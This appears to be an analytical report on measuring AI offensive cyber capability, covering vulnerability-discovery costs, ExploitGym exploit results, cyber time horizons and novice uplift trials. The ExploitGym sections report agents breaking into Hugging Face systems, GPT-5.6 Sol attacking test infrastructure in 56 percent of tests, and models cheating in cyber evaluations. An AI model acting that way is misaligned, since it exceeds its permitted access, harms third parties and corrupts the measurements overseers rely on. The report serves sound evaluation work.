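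A flaw can be correctly rated "high" without being ready to exploit. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low, but it bases these ratings on the type of crash and doesn't usually try to build an exploit. Some of the flaws are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over another part of the browser. The count of 271 therefore can't be compared with Ablon and Bogart's figure of about a month of searching per exploitable flaw.

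Review also takes much longer than the search. Anthropic describes human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had patches (dashboard quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, seven months after the project began, VulnCheck had counted 217 fixes (Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The unpatched flaws may still be real, but with so few fixed, the time from search to public confirmation mostly measures how long flaws wait for people to process them.

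Attackers can avoid most of that queue. They need only one usable flaw, so they can start with the reports that come with a working demonstration and ignore the doubtful ones. They also don't have to explain the flaw to anyone or wait for a patch. The cost per confirmed flaw in a defensive campaign like Glasswing therefore probably overstates what an attacker would pay for review.

### Programs without source code

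Most of the searches described so far used source code. Bajaj and colleagues also searched Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, for which source code is mostly unavailable. They found that models were poor at reading the machine code directly. A decompiler can turn machine code back into something like source code. The models made fewer false guesses when this decompiled code had accurate data types and meaningful names, but most of their guesses were still wrong. The researchers used another tool to test whether any input could trigger each suspected flaw, and a person still had to check the remaining ones.

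Firmware, the software built into devices, was harder to check because testing often requires the device itself. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended particular models. The recorded traffic showed that the agent's report of an encryption flaw was false, because the device never ran that part of the code.

The same group got far more results from the Linux kernel, where source code and automatic crash detection are both available. It found around 200 distinct crashes, more than 20 of which have received official vulnerability identifiers. The group used already generally available models, so these results don't depend on restricted systems such as Mythos. The paper describes working methods and does not measure speed, so it can't show how much longer it takes to find flaws in a closed program.

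Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source code of closed programs and then check its findings against the original programs. They report flaws in closed browsers and operating systems but give no details, because none had a patch at the time of writing. A baseline for closed software should have its own row, because the cost of searching open-source systems like OpenBSD or Linux is of little use in estimating the cost of searching closed ones.

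### Code that people had already searched

A search of neglected software may find many flaws because nobody has looked there, but AI has also found flaws in programs that experts have examined for years. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve new flaws in its encryption library, all found by AISLE's system. AISLE received credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with official identifiers from 2025, according to the company's post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). The 2025 count compares one AI system with everyone else who reported OpenSSL flaws that year, but nobody knows how many hours either side spent.

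A flaw's age is weaker evidence of how hard it was to find than it seems. The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years, but there is no record of how much time anyone spent examining the file containing it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage comes partly from searching every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone else has checked them.

A flaw that Bajaj and colleagues found in the core of Apple's operating systems supports this explanation. The programmers had written a size check backwards, and the mistake stayed in released versions for two and a half years. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to spot for anyone who reads that code and knows what to look for, but hard to find with a fuzzer. Another flaw, in the Linux kernel, survived more than four years of fuzzing because it appeared only when two operations overlapped with precise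 timing. An agent identified the related functions and directed a fuzzer at them.

### What has been measured against experts

Tests have measured AI's advantage over an ordinary fuzzer, at least for the competition's planted flaws, and the advantage of newer models over older ones on the same code. Mozilla's fixes rose from at most 30 a month to 423, but the number of people and the methods changed along with the model, so the increase doesn't show how much the model contributed.

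AI's advantage over expert searchers is mostly inferred, because none of these campaigns gave experts the same code and the same amount of time. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that no human team could have found 271 so quickly, which is plausible but untested. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they now find bugs more than ten times as fast, but there is no published count of the hours. Ciocarlie and colleagues give reasons to expect an advantage, arguing that AI agents can examine large programs without tiring and combine knowledge from several specialities.

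Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said that finding one exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel often took at least three to four weeks. At that rate, one person would need roughly 55 to 73 years to find 948. At $805 a day, each flaw would cost $12,000 to $16,000 in labour, about nine to thirteen times OpenAI's computing cost. The human figure is at least ten years old and leaves out abandoned searches. OpenAI's figure leaves out the labour of building the system and reviewing its results, but includes the cost of exploiting and patching the flaws. A large saving is very likely, but the ratio could be well above thirteen or well below nine.

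## Measuring how fast AI turns a flaw into a working exploit

Evaluators can control a test of exploit-building more tightly than a search for unknown flaws, because they can give every model the same flaw and check automatically whether its exploit works. Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that easy checking also helps the models, which can keep trying until an exploit passes.

Until spring 2026, the available tests were too easy. According to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the company released it. Epoch AI, a research group, says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the first tests used to compare them, which hid a large gap in their ability to build exploits. Scores on *ExploitGym*, which appeared in May 2026, are much further from the maximum. The University of California, Berkeley, directed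 the project, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

### What the models had to do

Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary open-source programs such as FFmpeg, 185 involve V8 (the part of Chrome that runs code from websites), and 193 involve the Linux kernel. For each task, a model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt, during which it can reset the target and try again any number of times.

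Nobody knows how many of the tasks can be solved, so a score of 100 percent may be impossible. Most of the flaws in ordinary programs came from automated fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues don't have a known exploit for every task.

An AI judge decides whether a model that retrieved the secret string used the intended flaw. To test such judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 exploits by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, wrongly accepting two of the 28 exploits that used a different flaw. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's exploits. At the same error rate of two in 58, about five of that model's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to change the ranking.

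### Results within two hours

The table shows how many flaws each model exploited with mitigations off.

| Model | All tasks (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
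| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both models exploited flaws in V8 at about the same rate as flaws in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview exploited about 21 percent of the flaws in each group, and GPT-5.5 exploited 15 percent of those in V8 and 14 percent of those in ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but the number of successful exploits is lower partly because V8 has far fewer tasks. The kernel was clearly harder for Mythos Preview, which exploited 6 percent of its flaws, but only slightly harder for GPT-5.5, which exploited 11 percent.

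Low scores don't always reflect a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Only Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may partly reflect better prompting.

OpenAI and Anthropic turned off their usual safety filters for these tests. With OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88 percent of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. The scores therefore show what an attacker could do with an unprotected model or a way around the filters.

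### Counting the failures

GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average. As with the OpenBSD search, the cost per working exploit must also include failed runs, so it is the average cost of all runs divided by the share that succeed.

GPT-5.5's runs averaged $34.55 and 69.8 minutes across all 898 tasks. The whole test cost about $31,000 and took 1,045 hours of agent time, or $259 and 8.7 hours for each of the 120 exploits. Running tasks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

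| Model | Average successful run | Per working exploit, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50 minutes, $23 | 8.7 hours, $259 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 55 minutes, no published cost | 9.7 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 minutes, $12 | 29 hours, $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 minutes, $9 | 31 hours, $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 minutes, $9 | 94 hours, $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 minutes, $8 | 67 hours, $1,303 |
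| GLM-5.1 | 63 minutes, $4 | 441 hours, $1,435 |

The correction reverses the ranking by cost. GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful runs, but it succeeded only four times, so including failed runs, each of its exploits cost more than five times as much as one of GPT-5.5's. Weak models tend to succeed only on easy flaws, which they exploit quickly and cheaply, so averaging only successful runs makes them look efficient.

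Abandoning failing attempts early can save an attacker money. Claude Opus 4.7 built fewer than half as many exploits as Opus 4.6, but each cost about a third as much because it spent less on failed runs. Both models had so few successes that the exact ratio is unreliable. GPT-5.5's failed runs cost $36 on average, more than its successful ones. Its cost of $259 per exploit includes those failures, so an attacker who could tell early which flaws were hopeless would pay much less.

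An exploit that used a different flaw from the intended one would serve an attacker just as well. Including these, GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times, at $148 and five hours per exploit, and Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times, at 6.8 hours per exploit. In the extra cases, the model had usually found a more useful flaw near the intended one. More rarely, it had concluded that the intended flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another. Because models can switch flaws in these ways, it is hard to test exploit-building separately from discovery.

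### More time and more models

The two-hour limit affects strong models more than weak ones. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits at the end of the six hours, with no clear sign of levelling off.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, exploited 24.9 percent of flaws in two hours and 33.7 percent in six, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). If no run stopped early, the model used about eight hours of agent time per exploit in the first two hours and 34 hours per exploit in the next four. Results under a time limit also depend partly on how fast the company's computers are. OpenAI ran the test on a faster version of its service, and some runs that finished within the limit would have exceeded it at the speed customers get.

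Different models exploited many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited 91 flaws, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Adding GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview therefore gives only 29 new exploits, at about $1,070 each. This is about four times GPT-5.5's average cost per exploit, because most of the money spent running it went on flaws that Mythos Preview had already exploited or that neither model could exploit.

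We can also use the overlap to estimate how many flaws are exploitable, with the formula introduced earlier for undiscovered flaws. Lists of 157 and 120 flaws with 91 in common give an estimate of 207. This is too low, because the models exploited 239 between them once the six-hour runs are included. The formula fails for the same reason as before, which is that both models do best on the easy cases.

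### What mitigations change

Wang and colleagues turned on standard mitigations, such as the shuffled memory layout, and had each model repeat the tasks it had completed.

| Model | Exploits without mitigations | Exploits with mitigations | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| The other four models | 38 | 0 | 0% |

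Mitigations widened the gap between the two best models. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many exploits as GPT-5.5 without mitigations and 2.1 times as many with them. Most of that difference came from V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept three of 27. GPT-5.5 did better in the kernel, where it kept eight of 22 and Mythos Preview kept three of 12.

The drop is somewhat larger than the effect of the mitigations. Because each repeat was a new attempt, some would have failed even under the original conditions. The models also didn't retry the flaws they had failed to exploit the first time, though they might have succeeded on a few.

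Wang and colleagues don't report how long the runs with mitigations on took or how much they cost. If all 898 tasks had taken the same time and money as before and produced only the exploits that worked with mitigations on, GPT-5.5 would have needed about 50 hours and $1,480 per exploit, and Mythos Preview about 34 hours. These rough figures are closer to what a real attacker would need than 8.7 hours and $259 are, but they still leave out some defences. The V8 tasks, for example, run V8 without the sandbox that surrounds it in Chrome.

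Tests on fully defended software suggest that models improved quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and build pieces of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Experts led these assessments, and OpenAI doesn't say how long they took or what they cost.

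### Scores of later models

OpenAI has published most of the later *ExploitGym* scores, but under changing conditions. The table also includes GPT-5.5's original result as a percentage.

| Model | Conditions | Share of tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original test, two hours | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, June 2026, no stated time limit | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, July 2026, two hours | 15.1% |
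| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI, June 2026, no stated time limit | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July 2026, two hours | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July 2026, six hours | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Launch of GPT-6 Astra, no time limit | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | 22.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch of GPT-6 Astra, no time limit | 42.4% |
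| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 48.5% |

The June scores come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the launch scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

GPT-5.5's score ranges from 13.4 to 25.95 percent, so the set-up can matter as much as a new generation of model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower with no time limit than with six hours. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes a new implementation of its test in isolated, closely monitored environments. This may explain the lower score, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The most reliable comparisons are between models tested together, such as GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, or GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra at Astra's launch.

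OpenAI had good reason to isolate the test, because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on *ExploitGym* tasks. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of those tests, and Astra in none. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model obtained the secret string, because a model that steals it from the test's own systems hasn't exploited the program.

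OpenAI's Linux search cost an average of $1,270 per exploit, including the search and the patches, so building the exploits alone cost less. The system exploited 55 percent of the flaws it had identified. This rate isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 11 percent on *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks, because the system started from flaws it had selected itself.

### Why dividing by 22 days doesn't work

Dividing the human median of 22 days by one of these times gives an estimate of AI's speed-up, but the result depends almost entirely on which figures are used. With GPT-5.5's 50-minute successful runs, the speed-up is 640 times. If the 22 days are converted to 126 working hours, it is 14 times using the corrected 8.7 hours and 2.5 times using the rough 50 hours with mitigations on.

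All of these ratios make AI look slower than it is, because they compare work done under different conditions. BUSBY's developers already knew the code and had rejected the hopeless cases before timing began. The models got a description and a trigger input for unfamiliar code, and their corrected time includes work on flaws that may be impossible to exploit. In V8, models did better on flaws that people had reported than on flaws that fuzzers had found, which suggests that they would also do better on flaws that a professional had selected.

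Reliability and mitigations have the opposite effect. BUSBY's exploits had to be reliable enough for a client, while a model passes *ExploitGym* if its exploit works once, on one known version of the program, after any number of resets. The main test also has no mitigations to bypass, while BUSBY's developers faced whatever defences their targets had at the time.

BUSBY's targets were also older, and many of its exploits worked on Windows, which *ExploitGym* doesn't cover. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects is, so a ratio can't serve even as an upper or lower limit.

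The choice of tasks alone can change a result several-fold. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results, describes a test in which Mythos Preview had 250 attempts at turning Firefox crashes into exploits, without the browser's sandbox. It succeeded fully in 72.4 percent of them, and Opus 4.6 in 0.8 percent. On *ExploitGym*'s V8 tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate was 21 percent. Both tests show a large gap between the two models, but they would give very different estimates of Mythos Preview's time per exploit.

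### Starting from a patch

A patch removes most of the work of finding a flaw and much of the work of diagnosing it, so n-days need their own baseline row. *ExploitGym* could measure how much time a patch saves, because evaluators can choose whether to supply it, but the main results all come from runs without the patch.

The closest test from 2025, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gave AI agents details of 40 known flaws from 25 real systems, whose makers had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each report. The five agents tested exploited between 32.5 and 67.5 percent of the flaws. The researchers had written a working exploit for every flaw, so all 40 tasks were possible, and most of the flaws were of types common in web applications. The results therefore don't show that the models of 2025 were better than Mythos Preview. *BountyBench* also doesn't report the time from patch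 to exploit.

ExploitBench, a 2026 benchmark of V8 flaws, more closely matches the conditions an attacker faces after a patch is released. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, models receive the patch, the flawed program and the repaired program, and have five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than *ExploitGym* because more mitigations stay on and the model is told less about the flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

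Astra's perfect score may come partly from memory, since its training data could have included the flaws and discussions of them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra's score fell to 39 percent. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when it hit fewer of the test's step limits. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during this test, so even a test built from known flaws partly measures the ability to find new ones.

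*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of cost, using fixes to Firefox. Firefox is open source, so a security fix can appear in the public code before users receive the update that contains it. During that gap, anyone can study the fix. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The exploits were one-click, meaning the victim only had to follow a link.

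The result is counted by release, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw per release. A release can contain dozens or even hundreds of security fixes, so an attacker can choose the most promising. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of getting into one version of Firefox through whichever of the fixed flaws is easiest to exploit. Exploiting a particular flaw, as *ExploitGym* requires, could cost much more.

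GLM 5.3 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI runs the filters that stopped GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym* on its own servers, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot control its use this way. GLM-5.1, an earlier version, exploited only four of *ExploitGym*'s 898 flaws.

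## Comparing people and AI on the same tasks

Dividing BUSBY's 22 days by a model's running time is not a valid comparison, because the developers and the model did different work. Researchers have tried two ways of comparing people and AI on the same tasks. One is to time experts, run a model on the same tasks and estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task it can manage, measured by the time experts take. The other is to run a randomised trial in which only some of the people have AI.

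### Measuring a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the time-horizon method for software engineering. Evaluators collect tasks that range from trivial to very long and record how long skilled people take over each. They then run a model on every task, preferably several times, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

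p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from 1 towards 0 as the logarithm of t grows. The model's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

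The same model therefore has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of half an hour. In general the 80 percent horizon is h / 4^(1/b), so comparing horizons at different success rates can make one model look several times better than another even if the two are equally capable. Both figures use the time a person would need as a measure of how hard the task is, and the model itself may take only a few minutes.

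### Whose time counts

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to hacking. The tasks came from five benchmarks and would take an expert an estimated half a second to 25 hours. In mid-2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes, and the length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling about every five months.

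A competition in March 2025 gave a 50 percent horizon ten times as long. AI teams took part in Cyber Apocalypse, a contest of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve a secret string. More than 8,000 human teams registered. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reported a horizon of about an hour of a median participant's effort.

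Part of the gap probably comes from who was timed. Peters relied heavily on records of the first team to solve each puzzle in earlier contests. If the fastest team needs six minutes for a puzzle that takes a typical expert an hour, a model that solves it gets credit for only a six-minute task. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so low. The competition study is unclear about whom it timed, since its text refers to a median participant but its chart caption refers to the top 1 percent of teams.

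Peters listed other weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, many of the human times were estimates made with AI's help, and all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles. This work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit that published a larger study in early 2026. Ten professional hackers helped set the times for its 291 tasks, some of which were based on real vulnerabilities. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

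Those runs had a limit of two million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The 10.5-hour figure is much less certain than the 3.1-hour one. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, the longest tasks took people about 6.8 hours, so 10.5 hours is longer than any task the model attempted. The summary also describes the larger-budget test as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed. A rerun helps even without extra tokens, because the model gets another chance at those tasks and keeps its earlier successes, including any that were lucky. If attempts were independent and b were 1, one retry at the old budget would raise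 a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, since models solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, but it could explain much of the increase.

Long tasks are scarce in these studies because experts are expensive. In a progress report on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters put the payments to the ten professionals at about $10,000. At Ablon and Bogart's daily rate, that would pay for about 12 days of one person's work, less than the median development time for one BUSBY exploit.

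### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own set of self-contained tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

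In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. On an index Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Two models are too few to show whether progress has permanently sped up.

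The tasks were also becoming too easy to be a useful measure. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Few people have been timed on these six tasks, so how long they take is uncertain.

Success on six out of six tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeating the same tasks doesn't show how a model would do on others. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such tasks the model can do would run from 54 to 100 percent. Measuring a horizon requires finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these tasks are too short to show that for Mythos Preview.

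### Larger budgets and longer attacks

AISI had kept the token limit low so that it could compare old models with new ones. Without the low limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. In AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80 percent horizon from about two to about 14 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at the lower budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If these models had a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be 2.9 months at the larger one.

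A low token limit hides success on long tasks in particular, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. Models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more. Like Lyptus's 10.5-hour estimate, though, the 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task AISI described in May. It also depends partly on the penalty AISI used to fit the curve, which is a standard way to keep an estimate finite when there are few failures.

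AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. These ranges have no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network, so the 20-hour estimate excludes the break-in. Much of the work is moving through a network rather than building a new exploit.

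In July, AISI and its US counterpart tried the same attack with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That gap may not last long, since AISI found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

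### From 12 hours to 22 days

BUSBY's median of 22 days, or roughly 126 working hours, is ten times as long as AISI's longest task, and about 25 times as long with the search included. The table extends the curve to 126 hours for the leading models in AISI's July figures, though the trend may not hold that far.

| Token limit | 80 percent horizon | Assumed doubling time | Time to reach 126 hours |
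|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 8 months | 48 months |
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 28 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 4.7 months | 15 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 9 months |

The projections range from early 2027 to mid-2030, and most of the difference comes from choices about the test. METR projects only six months ahead, and only when the trend seems to be holding.

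Even if the 14-hour horizon is accurate, we can't tell from it how the model would do on a 126-hour task today. That depends on b, which describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and AISI's tasks are too short to show this at longer lengths. The model would complete 57 percent of 126-hour tasks if b is 0.5, 31 percent if b is 1, and 5 percent if b is 2. An attacker who can check an exploit automatically and try again might find any of these rates good enough, so the date at which a model reaches 80 percent may not matter much.

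An exploit that takes 126 hours to develop may also differ from a 12-hour puzzle in more than length. Someone designed the puzzle to have a solution, while the developer of a real exploit may have to wait for the software to change. But models have already done work that would take people much longer than 12 hours, such as GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser. The curve could be wrong in either direction, and timing professionals on a few exploits that take weeks would be more informative than refitting the curve.

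Such timings would need to include professionals' failed attempts. If three people try to build an exploit and only one succeeds, after 60 hours, recording it as a 60-hour task would give the human baseline the same hindsight error as the OpenBSD search.

### A randomised trial of people with chatbots

Time horizons compare models with experts, but many attackers aren't experts. AISI commissioned RAND to study what AI does for less skilled people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave only half of them AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The chains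 covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Most of the gains in completing a whole chain were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

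A statistically insignificant result from a trial of this size doesn't rule out a large effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 30 to 48 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The trial would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that large. The harder chains provide even less information about uplift, because two completion rates close to zero can't differ by much.

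Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they may understate the speed-up because they leave out everyone who didn't finish. For example, in a hypothetical group of ten novices, the best three finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, those three finish in one hour each, and two weaker novices also finish, in four hours each. The average time among those who finish falls from 4 hours to 2.2, which looks like a 1.8-times speed-up, although AI made the best three novices four times faster.

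AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill and motivation to get started, rather than helping equally at every step. Guardrails also led models to refuse requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from models with guardrails, which is the right test for a public chatbot but not for a model without them.

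### The retest with agents

Within months, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same challenges again with Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, while people in the trial had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

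At least two things changed between the studies. The models were newer, and they could now act on their own. A person with a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out, notice what went wrong and describe the problem accurately, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. When something fails, an agent can read the error message itself and try something else. Neither study tested the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

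One agent also used progress that a different model had made on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, since real attackers could build on earlier break-ins in the same way. This reuse also makes the retest a slightly less reliable measure of ability. Shortcuts are common in such tests, and in July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

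The trial and the retest answer different questions. A trial with people measures what they achieve with a tool, including their mistakes, their patience and their willingness to trust it. An autonomous test measures what the tool can do when nobody gets in its way. If an agent alone succeeds with probability a, and a person without AI succeeds with probability p₀, then a person who simply lets the agent run gains at least

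a − p₀

Where p₀ is near zero, as it was for novices on the harder chains, almost all of the agent's success counts as uplift. But an agent that fails alone may still help an expert who can get it past the one step it can't complete, so a poor autonomous result can't show that a model is safe.

The formula also assumes that the person can get the agent running and that its guardrails don't stop them. No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find installing Claude Code daunting, but expect this barrier to drop quickly because chatbots can help with installation. That seems right, and a small trial that gave novices the agent instead of a chatbot would settle the question.

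### Who gains the most

The trial suggests that novices gain more than technical people, but this may depend on how hard the task is. If AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by four, a 2 percent chance would become 8 percent, a 33 percent chance would become 67 percent, and a 95 percent chance would become 99 percent. The person who started at 33 percent would gain by far the most percentage points. That person may be a novice if the chain is easy, or a trained specialist if it is hard.

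This would reconcile the trial with the view of staff at Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. In *Model Evaluation*, they judged that GPT-5.3 Codex would be most useful to moderately skilled operators and would help highly skilled ones with narrow subtasks. This judgment is an opinion rather than a trial result, but it fits the three-hour horizon that Lyptus found for the same model, since an expert whose project lasts weeks could hand over only small pieces of it. Later models can take on much larger pieces.

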